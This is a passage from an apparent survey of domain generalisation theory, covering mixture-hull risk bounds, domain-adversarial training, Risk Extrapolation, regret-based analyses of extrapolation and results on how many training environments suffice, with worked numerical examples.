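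They recommend collecting training data from more diverse environments, so that the hull is more likely to contain the test environment, and reducing $\varepsilon$ by giving the classifier features from which it is hard to tell the training environments apart. In *MADG*, Dayal, Cenkeramaddi and colleagues (2023) later proved a similar bound for tasks with more than two classes. They replaced the H-divergence with a distance based on how confidently a classifier prefers one label to the others, but kept both $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$.

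### The bound without ε

The bound of Albuquerque and colleagues adds $\varepsilon$ even for a test environment inside the hull. This is odd, because we know from the last section that the risk there equals the weighted average of the training risks.

With shared labels there is no need to. Suppose that one labelling rule $f$ holds everywhere and belongs to the class $\mathcal{H}$. The set of inputs where $h$ is wrong is then the set where $h$ and $f$ disagree, so one of the detectors in $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$ picks it out. Its probability can differ between the test environment and the nearest mixture by at most $\delta/2$. The risk on the nearest mixture is the weighted average of the training risks, and therefore

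$$R_U(h) = P_U(h\neq f) \;\le\; P_{\bar U}(h\neq f) + \tfrac12\delta \;=\; \sum_i \pi_i R_i(h) + \tfrac12\delta.$$

Albuquerque and colleagues derive nearly the same bound halfway through their proof. They then replace the distance to the nearest mixture with the average distance to the separate training environments, which introduces $\varepsilon$. They also omit the factor of ½, which makes the bound looser but not wrong. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound without $\varepsilon$. It adds a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between the test environment and the mixture to the weighted training risk. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance we would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The bound holds for any mixture, so we can choose the one that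 makes it lowest.

Suppose a model is wrong for 4 per cent of younger patients and 14 per cent of older ones. Its risk is then 0.06 at hospital A and 0.11 at B. Hospital C, with 50 per cent younger patients, lies inside the hull, while D lies outside it:

| Hospital | Younger patients | Actual risk | Bound without ε | Bound with ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (inside) | 50% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| D (outside) | 90% | 0.05 | 0.16 | 1.26 |

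A risk can't exceed 1, so the bound with $\varepsilon$ is useless for both hospitals. The example also shows why we can't use upper bounds to rank environments. D has a higher bound than C but a lower risk. The risk on D is even lower than the risk on any mixture of A and B, because D has more of the patients who are easy to diagnose.

The extra term can also make the bound worse when we follow the advice to collect diverse data. Suppose we add a training hospital that has only older patients. The hull grows, and no test environment ends up further from it than before. But $\varepsilon$ rises from 1 to 1.6, so the bound for D gets worse by 0.6, even though the model's risk on younger and older patients hasn't changed. Without $\varepsilon$, an additional training environment can make the bound worse only if the new nearest mixture has a higher risk than the old one, because the distance to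 the hull can't increase.

If the labelling rules differ, the average rule $f_\pi$ applies the diagnoses of A's doctors to B's scans as well as to A's, but the model's risk at A measures only how well the model matches A's doctors on A's scans. The $\varepsilon$ term covers this gap. We can still avoid needing $\varepsilon$ by mixing joint distributions of scans and diagnoses, so that every scan keeps the diagnosis from its own hospital.

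### Defining out-of-distribution data by the hull

People often call any environment that is missing from the training data *out-of-distribution*. Zhang and colleagues, who first gave their paper the title *Are All Unseen Data Out-of-Distribution?*, argue that this is too broad. On their definition, an environment is out-of-distribution only if its divergence from every mixture of the training environments is greater than $\varepsilon$. They then give two bounds, which differ in what they add to the weighted training risk and the label disagreement:

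- if the test environment is in the hull, the bound adds $2\varepsilon$;
- if it is not in the hull, the bound adds $\delta + \varepsilon$.

The bound for environments inside the hull is looser than the bound for those outside whenever $\delta$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, although it is described as the tighter of the two. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound adds 0.6 inside the hull and 0.4 outside.

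The $2\varepsilon$ arises because Zhang and colleagues bound the distance from a training environment to the test environment by adding two distances, one from the training environment to the nearest mixture and one from that mixture to the test environment, and allow $\varepsilon$ for each. A test environment inside the hull is its own nearest mixture, so the second distance is zero. This leaves a single $\varepsilon$, as in Albuquerque and colleagues, and with shared labels we can drop that one too.

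The definition and the theorem are also inconsistent for environments just outside the hull, with $\delta$ between 0 and $\varepsilon$. These environments aren't out-of-distribution according to the definition, but the theorem treats them as if they were. The easiest fix is to apply the $2\varepsilon$ bound to every environment within $\varepsilon$ of the hull. The bound is correct there, since $\delta + \varepsilon \le 2\varepsilon$, and lower than the bound for any environment further away. Zhang and colleagues may have intended this, because they explain the tighter bound by saying that the environment is close enough to the training mixture.

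Using $\varepsilon$ as the threshold has another problem, which this repair doesn't fix. The more the training environments differ, the further away a test environment has to be to count as out-of-distribution. A neural network can presumably tell Zhang and colleagues' upright photographs from the ones turned by 60 degrees almost perfectly, which would put $\varepsilon$ close to its maximum of 2. Hardly any environment could then count as out-of-distribution, not even photographs turned by 150 degrees. But if the training environments are almost identical, nearly everything else is out-of-distribution.

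Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to explain their learning curves, in which more training data steadily reduced the error on mildly shifted images but not on strongly shifted ones, but the bound doesn't contain the number of training examples. More data may reduce the training risks, but this lowers the bound by the same amount inside and outside the hull. The test error could exceed the training risk by anything up to $2\varepsilon$ inside the hull and $\delta+\varepsilon$ outside it, so the theorem is compatible with a rising, falling or flat curve in both cases. Zhao and colleagues quote a version of Ben-David and colleagues' bound that does depend on the sample size, through a margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ for $n$ examples. That margin shrinks in the same way for near and distant test environments.

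Their paper does contain a formula with the sample size in it, for a linear classifier whose input is a single number. In one training environment, the two classes follow bell curves centred on $-\mu$ and $\mu$. In the other training environment both centres are higher by $\Delta_0$, and in the test environment they are higher by $\Delta_1$. With $N$ training examples, half from each environment, the expected test error is

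$$\tfrac12\big[\Phi(-k(\mu+s)) + \Phi(-k(\mu-s))\big], \qquad s = \Delta_1 - \tfrac12\Delta_0, \quad k = \sqrt{N/(N+1)},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Take $\mu = 1$ and $\Delta_0 = 1.2$. For a test shift of 0.6, halfway between the training environments, the error falls from 17.0 per cent with 10 examples to 15.9 per cent with unlimited data. For a test shift of 3, it *rises* from 45.5 to 46.0 per cent. So more data really can make things worse far from the training environments.

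But the rise in error with more data doesn't depend on whether the test environment is inside the hull. The test environment halfway between the training ones is inside the factor hull but outside the mixture hull, because averaging two bell curves doesn't give a bell curve in the middle. The error depends on the test shift only through $s$, the distance from the middle of the pooled data. If we set $\Delta_0$ to 6 and test on the training environment with no shift, the error still rises with more data, from 48.6 to 48.9 per cent. The classifier puts its cut-off near 3, above almost all the examples of both classes in that environment. A training environment lies inside every version of the hull, yet the error here follows the pattern that the theorem is supposed to explain for environments outside.

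### Reference sets larger than the hull

Sicilia and colleagues noticed that the proof of Albuquerque and colleagues only requires that the average divergence between any distribution in the hull and the training environments is at most $\varepsilon$. The proof hardly uses the fact that the hull consists of mixtures, so we can replace the hull with any other set of distributions that meets this condition.

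Sicilia and colleagues illustrate this with two training environments, one with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 2 and the other from 2 to 4. Inputs spread evenly from 1 to 3 aren't a mixture of these, because any mixture with inputs between 1 and 2 has just as many between 0 and 1. But this distribution still meets the condition, so it belongs to a larger reference set. They construct this set by drawing a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around each training environment and taking the region where all the balls overlap. This region always contains the hull.

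The larger set matches our intuition better, because it can include environments that lie between the training environments without being mixtures of them, such as photographs turned by 30 degrees. But the bound is of little use in these cases. In the example, a classifier can separate the two training environments perfectly, so $\varepsilon$ is 2. Since no divergence can be greater than 2, every distribution is in the reference set, including one with inputs from 100 to 102. The distance to the set is always zero, but the bound still adds $\varepsilon/2 = 1$ to the training risk, so it doesn't rule out any error rate.

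The general proof has the same weakness. Sicilia and colleagues start from a bound that contains half the average divergence between the test environment and the individual training environments. They then use the triangle inequality to split this term into a distance to the reference set and a distance across it. The resulting bound can be looser than the original, but never tighter. A larger reference set improves on the bound with the hull and $\varepsilon$, but we saw above that this bound was already too loose.

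### Making the training environments look alike

The most influential idea to come out of these bounds is *domain-adversarial training*, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced for cases where unlabelled test data are available. A feature network turns each input into features, and a task classifier predicts the label from them. A second classifier, the discriminator, predicts from the same features which environment the input came from. The feature network is trained to lower the task classifier's error and raise the discriminator's. If training succeeds, the two environments have similar features, and the divergence between them is small.

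In domain generalisation no test data are available, so the discriminator can only compare training environments. The bound of Albuquerque and colleagues justifies this comparison because its $\varepsilon$ term measures the distance between training environments. As Sicilia and colleagues remark, the bound of Ben-David and colleagues does not obviously justify it, because the distance in that bound is between training and test environments.

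Albuquerque and colleagues trained networks in this way, with one discriminator per training environment to recognise inputs from that environment. They used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, training on three styles and testing on the fourth. Average accuracy was 73.6 per cent, compared with 71.6 for ERM. The gain was largest on sketches (66.2 against 61.4 per cent), while accuracy on photographs fell from 90.0 to 88.1.

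For these results, Albuquerque and colleagues used data from the test style to decide which version of each network to keep. When they used only training data, the average accuracy of their method dropped to between 65.6 and 68.8 per cent, depending on the selection criterion. They avoided this problem in a test on brain recordings, where the task was to recognise a person's emotional state and each of 15 people was an environment. There they chose the networks using recordings from people other than those tested. Adversarial training reached 55.8 per cent accuracy and ERM reached 52.0.

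It is unclear how much of the gain comes from reducing $\varepsilon$. With shared labels, the relevant bound contains only the training risk and $\delta$. Making the training environments more alike could help if it also brings the test environment closer. Albuquerque and colleagues found that the divergence between test and training environments fell in most cases, but the method doesn't guarantee this. Sicilia and colleagues worry that the test environment may end up further outside their reference set, which shrinks as the training environments move together. They therefore add a step to adversarial training that keeps the training environments diverse.

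Zhao and colleagues show with an example that alignment can ruin a solvable task. The training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 above −½. The test inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 below 1½. A classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½ is perfect in both environments. Adding 1 to every training input and subtracting 1 from every test input spreads both sets of features evenly between 0 and 1, so the divergence is zero. But the correct label is now 1 above ½ in training and 1 below ½ in the test. Any classifier that uses these features is right in one environment wherever it is wrong in the other, so its two risks add up to 1. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues still holds, because the alignment has raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.

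If both were training environments, the conflict between their labels would show up as a high training risk. The training risk does not reflect the conflict when an unseen environment's features coincide with the training features but its labels are reversed.

Alignment can also force a classifier to make errors when label frequencies differ between environments. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a disease at one hospital and 40 per cent at another, and the features have exactly the same distribution at both. A classifier that uses these features then diagnoses the disease in the same share $q$ of patients at each hospital. Its risk is at least $|q - 0.1|$ at the first and $|q - 0.4|$ at the second, so the two risks add up to at least 0.3, even if every scan shows clearly whether the patient is ill. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general version for features that match only approximately.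 *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that when label frequencies differ, algorithms that align features and minimise the training error are "fundamentally flawed".

A change in label frequencies alone need not increase the risk much. Yeom and colleagues prove a bound in which its contribution is the change in each label's frequency times the model's risk on that label, summed over the labels. Suppose a model misses 5 per cent of patients with the disease and wrongly diagnoses 2 per cent of the others. If the share of patients with the disease rises from 10 to 40 per cent, the risk can increase by at most 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.021. The large errors in the previous example come from forcing the features to match.

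It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. Sicilia and colleagues say the conditions for the lower bound are difficult to check and assume that the problem doesn't arise, though they mention a variant of adversarial training that reweights the data to correct for different label frequencies. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* avoids aligning the inputs. In its example, one hospital has many cases of pneumonia and another has many enlarged hearts, so alignment may match the features of one condition with those of the other. The method instead aligns the average predictions for each condition separately.

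### The hull as an assumption

Albuquerque and colleagues treated a test environment inside the hull as a special case of a more general bound. Some recent papers assume from the start that the test environment is inside the hull, which removes $\delta$ from the bound. *Beyond Normal References* (2026), on detecting anomalies from a few examples, first proves a bound that includes the distance between the test environment and a mixture of the training environments. It then simplifies the bound by explicitly assuming that the test environment lies in the hull.

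The justification is weaker in *Prototypical Progressive Alignment and Reweighting for Generalizable Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which is about labelling every pixel of an image. The paper creates several training environments from a single real one by changing brightness and colour. It cites Albuquerque and colleagues for the claim that the test distribution is a combination of the training distributions, and sets the distance to the hull to zero. But Albuquerque and colleagues only considered what would follow if this were true. Images from a new source seem very unlikely to have the same distribution as a mixture of recoloured training images.

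Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, try to defend the assumption that the test environment is in the hull. They want to bound how much worse a model can do in the test environment than in training, compared with the best possible model in each case. The assumption lets them replace this unknown quantity with one that involves only pairs of training environments. They use the result to justify matching the first and second derivatives of the loss across training environments. They concede that the assumption looks restrictive but say it "generally holds", because it holds when every training distribution is a Gaussian, a mixture of enough Gaussians can approximate any smooth distribution, and earlier papers have made similar assumptions.

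The first reason is wrong as it stands. Suppose the training distributions are Gaussians centred on 0 and 4, the test distribution is a Gaussian centred on 2, and all three have a standard deviation of 1. About 68 per cent of test inputs lie between 1 and 3, but only 16 per cent of inputs from each training environment do, so the same is true of any mixture of the two. The result about approximating smooth distributions is correct, but it requires us to choose the centres and widths of the Gaussians to suit the distribution we want to approximate. In domain generalisation the training environments are fixed, and we can only choose their weights.

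The appeal to earlier papers is reasonable for some tasks. Chen and colleagues cite Sagawa and colleagues, who studied test sets in which only the proportions of known groups change, so the hull contains them by construction. Chen and colleagues run some of their experiments on the same three tasks, Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, and the others on DomainBed, a group of benchmarks that includes PACS. In PACS, a model can be trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested on sketches, which are not a mixture of the other three under any weights. Their method matched the best existing ones on DomainBed too, but a theorem about test environments inside the hull can't explain that result.

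## How much harder is it to do well outside the hull?

The bounds in the last section get weaker as the test environment moves away from the mixture hull. But a weak bound doesn't prove that the task is hard, because the actual risk may be far below the bound. To prove that it is hard, we must specify which environments outside the hull can occur and show that every learning method does badly on some of them. These environments usually include mixtures with negative weights. As before, "hull" means the mixture hull unless we name another.

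### Negative weights

The risk on a mixture is the weighted average of the training risks. The algebra behind this never uses the fact that the weights are non-negative, so it also holds for affine combinations. Suppose a model has risks of 0.05 and 0.20 in two training environments. With weights of −0.5 and 1.5, its extrapolated risk is

$$-0.5 \times 0.05 + 1.5 \times 0.20 = 0.275,$$

which is higher than both training risks.

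Some of these combinations are real environments, such as hospital D, which has weights of 1.2 on A and −0.2 on B. But weights of −1 on A and 2 on B give −1 × 80 + 2 × 30 = −20 per cent younger patients and 120 per cent older ones. These shares add up to 100 per cent, but they aren't probabilities because one is negative. The extrapolated risk can then be impossible at any real hospital. The model in the last section had a risk of 0.06 at A and 0.11 at B, so its extrapolated risk is −0.06 + 2 × 0.11 = 0.16, which is more than the 0.14 it would have at a hospital with only older patients.

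How negative the weights can be depends on how much the training environments overlap. If an input occurs in only one environment, any negative weight on that environment gives the input a negative probability. Almost no photograph could come from both Zhang and colleagues' upright environment and their environment turned by 60 degrees. Affine combinations of these two therefore include almost no real environments beyond their mixtures, and they don't include photographs turned by 150 degrees.

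Krueger and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, give an example with four training environments and two yes-or-no features. Depending on the environment, the first feature is present in 40 or 60 per cent of examples, and the second in 10 or 90 per cent. If the weights on the environments can go down to −½, the share of examples with the first feature stays between 20 and 80 per cent, but the share with the second can take impossible values, since it ranges from −70 to 170 per cent.

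### Making the training risks equal

Krueger and colleagues avoid the problem by working with the risks directly, whether or not a combination corresponds to a real distribution. Their method, Risk Extrapolation, has two versions. The first minimises the worst extrapolated risk when no weight may be lower than $-a$. For a given model, the worst case puts a weight of $-a$ on every training environment except the one with the highest risk, which gets all the remaining weight. With some rearranging, this gives

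$$\max_{\sum_e\lambda_e=1,\;\lambda_e\ge -a}\; \sum_e \lambda_e R_e(f) \;=\; \max_e R_e(f) \;+\; a\sum_e \Big(\max_{e'} R_{e'}(f) - R_e(f)\Big).$$

The first term is the worst training risk, which group DRO minimises. The second penalises the gaps between the worst risk and the others. With $a = 0.5$, a model with risks of 0.05 and 0.20 has an objective of 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.275, as before. A model with a risk of 0.21 in both environments has an objective of 0.21, so minimising the objective selects it, even though it is worse in both. If the first model improved from 0.05 to 0.01 in its better environment, its objective would rise to 0.295.

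The second version adds a penalty on the variance of the training risks to their sum:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f), \dots, R_m(f)\big) + \sum_e R_e(f).$$

This objective is lower for the model with two risks of 0.21 once $\beta$ is above about 30. Krueger and colleagues found the variance version simpler, more stable and more effective. In both versions, a strong enough penalty outweighs any reduction in risk that comes from letting the training risks differ.

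Equal risks are useful because a model with risk $r$ in every training environment also has risk $r$ in every affine combination of them, however extreme the weights. Suppose a small model can do well on younger or on older patients but not on both, and both training hospitals have mostly younger patients. ERM and group DRO will then favour the younger patients. If the two hospitals have different age mixes, their risks can only be equal if the model does equally well on both age groups, and then its risk is the same for any age mix. Krueger and colleagues give a similar example in which equalising the risks finds the best worst-case model, while ERM and group DRO can miss it.

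### The coloured digits

The main test of Risk Extrapolation uses a task that Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST in 2019. The network has to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so no classifier that relies on shape alone can be right more than 75 per cent of the time. Each digit is also coloured red or green. The colour matches the label 80 per cent of the time in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent in the test environment.

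The test environment is an exact affine combination of the training environments, since only the share of matching colours changes and 8 × 80 − 7 × 90 = 10. The weights of 8 and −7 put it very far outside the hull. These are the accuracies that Krueger and colleagues report, in per cent:

| Training | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
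| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Risk Extrapolation, minimax | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| Risk Extrapolation, variance | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| ERM on digits without colour | 73.5 | 73.0 |

Invariant risk minimisation, also from Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every training environment.

Comparing two simple classifiers shows why group DRO fails. One uses colour and is wrong 20 and 10 per cent of the time in the two training environments. The other uses shape and is wrong 25 per cent of the time in both. Group DRO compares the worst risks, 0.20 and 0.25, and selects colour, which is wrong 90 per cent of the time in the test environment. The minimax objective is $0.20 + 0.1a$ for colour and 0.25 for shape, so it selects shape once $a$ is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues observed the same with real networks. Of the networks they trained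 with different values of $\beta$, the one with $\beta = 100$ had the lowest worst-case training risk, so group DRO would have selected it. Stronger penalties raised the training risks but made the network rely less on colour.

These numbers may not be reliable, because some come from hyperparameters that researchers had tuned on the test environment, and because the results depend heavily on when the penalty is increased. Increasing it after about 100 passes through the data worked best. If the penalty is strong from the start, the network learns to give the same output for every input. If it is increased too late, the network has already memorised the training examples, so all the training losses are close to zero and there is no difference between them left to penalise.

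Krueger and colleagues also made versions of the task in which the training environments differed in how often certain digits or shades of colour occurred. They tried 340 random hyperparameter settings for each. In some of the most unbalanced cases, the variance version beat chance in only 2 to 24 per cent of trials, and invariant risk minimisation never did.

The variance version lost its advantage on DomainBed when models were chosen using only data from the training environments. Its average accuracy was 52.1 per cent on the coloured digits, against 52.0 for ERM, and 85.8 per cent on PACS, against 85.7. The result on the coloured digits isn't surprising, because a network that uses colour scores higher on validation data from the training environments.

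Risk Extrapolation beat ERM and invariant risk minimisation on two simulated control tasks. Krueger and colleagues added misleading features to the agent's observations and multiplied these features by 1 and 2 in the two training environments and by 3 in the test, so the test lies outside the factor hull. They chose the hyperparameters on a different control task.

### When some environments are noisier than others

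A model's risk can be high in an environment because the model is bad or because the labels there are hard to predict. Risk Extrapolation does not distinguish between these causes. If one training environment has noisy labels, the method may make the model worse in the others to equalise the risks.

It can also make the model rely on the wrong features, as Krueger and colleagues show with a small linear example. In a simplified version, an input $X_1$ causes the label $Y$, which in turn causes a second input $X_2$:

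$$Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2.$$

The noise terms $N_Y$ and $N_2$ are independent and average zero. A model that predicts $uX_1 + vX_2$ has an expected squared error of

$$(u+v-1)^2\sigma_1^2 + (v-1)^2\sigma_Y^2 + v^2\sigma_2^2,$$

where $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of $X_1$, $N_Y$ and $N_2$. If the training environments differ only in $\sigma_2$, equal risks require $v = 0$, and the best remaining choice is $u = 1$, so the model uses only the cause. But if they differ only in $\sigma_Y$, equal risks require $v = 1$, and then $u = 0$ is best. The model now ignores the cause, and its risk is $\sigma_2^2$, which can be arbitrarily high in a new environment.

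Simulations with more variables gave the same result. When the noise in the labels varied, the squared error in the learned weights on the effects was 19.2 in one version, compared with 0.1 for invariant risk minimisation. Krueger and colleagues tried to correct for this by subtracting each environment's label variance from its risk, but the correction didn't work.

In linear regression with the same true rule in every environment, noisier environments should get less weight. *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training* (2025) uses Aitken's theorem to show that the best weights are inversely proportional to the noise variance. Group DRO and Risk Extrapolation instead give noisy environments more weight when their high risk comes from the noise.

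Risks can differ even when the noise for each kind of input is the same everywhere. If older patients are harder to diagnose, even the best possible model has a higher risk at B than at A. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) therefore reweights the examples before comparing risks. At the hospitals, we could weight the patients so that both have the same age mix. The paper proves that a model that uses only reliable features always has equal weighted risks. For linear regression, it also proves the converse if the training environments are diverse enough. The method is hard to apply because we need to know, or learn, which features are reliable before we can compute the weights.

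### Extrapolation as a repeated game

Risk Extrapolation came without a proof that extrapolating is harder than interpolating. A game with a single round can't show this either, since with or without negative weights, the adversary only needs to consider a finite list of extreme choices. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore studied a game with $T$ rounds. In each round:

1. The player picks a model $\theta_t$.
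2. The adversary picks weights for the training environments.
3. The player suffers the risk $f_t(\theta_t)$ on the resulting combination, and gets to see the whole function $f_t$.

The player's *regret* is the total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\theta_t) - \min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\theta).$$

Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than $T$, and the average regret per round then goes to zero. The loss is *strongly convex*, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount as a function of the model's parameters.

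Inside the hull, regret grows as $\log T$. We can see why in an example where the model is a single number $\theta$ and the two training environments have risks of $\theta^2$ and $(\theta-1)^2$. A mixture with weight $\lambda$ on the second has a risk of $(\theta-\lambda)^2$ plus a constant. ERM on all past rounds picks the average of the past values of $\lambda$, and a short calculation shows that round $t$ adds

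$$\frac{(\lambda_t - \text{average})^2}{t}$$

to its regret. The adversary can always choose 0 or 1, whichever is at least ½ away from the average, so each round adds between $1/(4t)$ and $1/t$. The sum of $1/t$ over $T$ rounds is roughly $\log T$.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate, even if it knows all the training environments in advance. Their lower bound is proportional to $g^2 \log T$, where $g$ is the steepest slope that the adversary can force by picking an environment, whatever model the player picks. If one model is the best in every training environment, $g$ is zero and the bound is zero too. The number of environments doesn't appear in the bound.

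With negative weights, the picture changes. If the adversary can react to the player's choices, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. The proof uses two training environments. With weights that may go down to −0.5, their risks are

$$f_1(\theta) = \theta^2, \qquad f_2(\theta) = \theta^4 + \theta^2.$$

Both functions are bowl-shaped, but their combination with weights 1.5 and −0.5 is $\theta^2 - \tfrac12\theta^4$, which rises and then falls without limit as $\theta$ moves away from 0. If the player's $\theta$ is between −1 and 1, the adversary plays this combination, and the player's loss is at least 0. Otherwise the adversary plays $f_1$, and the loss is at least 1.

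If the player stays between −1 and 1 in at most half of the rounds, the player's total loss is at least $T/2$. A fixed choice of $\theta = 0$ would have lost nothing, so the regret is at least $T/2$. If the player stays there in more than half of the rounds, a fixed choice of $\theta = 2$ would have done better, with a loss of −4 in each of those rounds and 4 in each of the others. Its total loss is negative, and the regret again works out to at least $T/2$.

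Rosenfeld and colleagues then weaken the adversary, who must now commit to every choice before the game starts. Sublinear regret becomes possible, but achieving it is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. To show this, they take any network of points and links and construct two strongly convex risks from it. The minimum of one affine combination of these risks reveals the size of the largest group of points with no links between them, which is NP-hard to find even to within a factor of two. The adversary plays this combination in every round, so after the first round the only difficulty is computing its minimum.

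Even if we ignore computing time, the regret against this weaker adversary still grows at least as fast as $\sqrt T$. Rosenfeld and colleagues derive this from a known result about combining expert predictions, but a simple example shows the idea. Suppose three training environments have risks of $\tfrac12(\theta+\tfrac12)^2$, $\tfrac12(\theta-\tfrac12)^2$ and $\theta^2$, where the player chooses $\theta$ between −1 and 1. Twice the first minus the third is $\theta + \tfrac14$, and twice the second minus the third is $-\theta+\tfrac14$. If the adversary tosses a coin each round to choose between these two combinations, the player's expected loss is ¼ per round for any choice of $\theta$. With hindsight, the best fixed choice is 1 or −1, depending on which combination came up more often, and its total loss is lower by about $0.8\sqrt T$ on average.

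A noisy version of ERM, which adds a random term to the total risk before minimising it, achieves the $\sqrt T$ rate if it can find the minimum. Ignoring constants, $\log T$ is about 7 and $\sqrt T$ is about 32 after 1,000 rounds. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that extrapolation is exponentially harder to compute than interpolation but doesn't need much more data.

### Do these results apply to real environments?

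A loss of −4 is suspicious because a squared error can't be negative. Rosenfeld and colleagues give a regression task that produces the two risks. When weights can go down to −0.5, the first environment always contains the same example, and the second contains two other examples with equal probability. Weights of 1.5 and −0.5 would therefore give the first example a probability of 150 per cent and each of the others −25 per cent, so no such environment exists.

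All three negative results depend on combinations like this. In the game, the loss on each example is strongly convex, so the average loss over any real distribution is strongly convex too, whether the distribution lies inside the hull or not. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ERM has a regret of order $\log T$ against *any* sequence of strongly convex losses, provided their slopes are bounded. So if the adversary had to choose real environments, ERM's regret would grow only as $\log T$, however far from the hull they were. The theorems show that it is hard to guard against every affine combination of risks, which is the aim of Risk Extrapolation, but they don't show that real environments outside the hull are hard.

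The positive results don't show that such environments are easy either, because low regret is a much weaker goal than doing well in a new environment. In the example with risks of $\theta^2$ and $(\theta-1)^2$, if the first 100 rounds all use the first environment, ERM picks $\theta = 0$. If round 101 then uses the second environment, ERM's loss jumps from 0 to 1, but its regret rises by only about 0.01, because the best fixed model in hindsight would have done almost as badly. Domain generalisation is about the loss in round 101. Regret is a better measure for a system that can retrain after each new environment, and Rosenfeld and colleagues recommend it for that purpose, arguing that real test environments are rarely chosen to do as much damage as possible.

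Neural networks don't have convex losses, so neither the positive nor the negative theorems apply to them directly. Rosenfeld and colleagues take their results as evidence that reweighting the training distributions might not be a suitable model of extrapolation to new domains in general.

### How many training environments does a learner need?

We can also ask how many environments a learner has to see, whatever their position relative to the hull. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, assume that the training and test environments are random draws from the same distribution over environments. They give the learner $E$ training environments and unlimited data from each. Even so, in the worst case its expected error exceeds the lowest possible error by at least

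$$c\,\min\left(\frac{m-1}{Eh},\; \sqrt{\frac{m-1}{E}}\right).$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $m$ is the number of different inputs, and $h$ measures how consistent the labels are across environments. The model class has to be flexible enough to label the $m$ inputs in every possible way.

In the hard cases, each environment is much like one coin toss. Its labels are drawn at random, and the learner has to estimate which labels are more common across environments. More data from one environment only shows the result of that toss more clearly. Cutting the excess error to a tenth takes 100 times as many environments if they barely agree, and 10 times as many if they agree strongly.

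Wang and colleagues tested this on the coloured digits. They drew the share of matching colours at random for each training environment and tested with a share of 50 per cent. ERM's accuracy rose from 67.0 per cent with 4 environments to 72.3 with 10 and 74.4 with 192, close to the maximum of 75. Group DRO's results were almost identical. Each environment had about 7,000 images, so the amount of training data grew with the number of environments.

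Most of this improvement took place inside the hull. With four random shares, there is already an 87.5 per cent chance that some lie above 50 per cent and some below, in which case the test environment is an exact mixture of the training environments. The extra environments probably helped because they brought the average share closer to 50 per cent, where colour is useless in the pooled data.

Wang and colleagues also blame a lack of training environments for the failures on the original coloured digits, where the shares are 80 and 90 per cent in training and 10 per cent in the test. But their theorem doesn't cover that case, because the test environment isn't drawn from the same distribution as the training environments. A hundred more training environments between 80 and 90 per cent wouldn't help ERM or group DRO, since colour would still predict the label better than shape in every one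 of them.

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, also draw environments at random, but they want a model whose error stays below a threshold in nearly all environments. They assume that some model in the class stays below a slightly lower threshold in every environment. Choosing the model with the lowest worst-case error across the training environments then works, whereas ERM can fail for the same reason as in the example from Mohri and colleagues. With $n$ training environments, the share of new environments where the chosen model's error exceeds the threshold is at most about $d/n$, ignoring logarithms. Here $d$ measures how freely models in the class can do well in some environments and badly in others. It is the size of the largest set of environments such that, for every subset, some model has a low error on that subset and a high error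 on the rest.

All these results assume that the test environment comes from the same source as the training environments. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, drop that assumption and let an adversary choose all the environments. They are motivated by the case of a diagnostic tool that is trained on data from large research hospitals and has to work for rural patients. Because no learner can guarantee low error in general, they compare the learner with all the models that have low error in every training environment. In the test environment, the learner has to do almost as well as the *worst* of these. If the training data leave models whose predictions for rural patients differ widely, the guarantee is empty, as it should be. King and Zeng made the same point about models that agree on the data but give different predictions far away from it.

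The number of examples needed to meet this standard with $k$ training environments is roughly proportional to $k$ times the complexity of the model class. If the comparison also includes models that fail in, say, 1 per cent of the training environments, the factor of $k$ disappears. A labelled sample from the test environment reduces the worst-case number of training examples only if it is large enough to learn from on its own.

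### Replacing the hull with other sets

Enlarging the hull with negative weights includes impossible environments and misses many possible ones. Some recent robust optimisation work instead guards against sets of valid distributions that aren't limited to mixtures. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider a shop deciding how much of a new coffee product to stock, using only sales data for similar products. They object to the hull because we can't adjust its size, and because one unusual product stretches it and makes the decision too cautious.

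They represent each distribution as a point, using a long list of averages that identifies it uniquely. They then draw a small ball around most of these points and guard against every distribution whose point lies in the ball. A parameter $\nu$ limits the share of training distributions that the ball may leave out. If it leaves none out, the ball also contains every mixture of them, because a mixture's point is a weighted average of the training points. Guarding against the whole ball is then at least as cautious as guarding against the hull, so the method can be less cautious only by leaving out unusual distributions.

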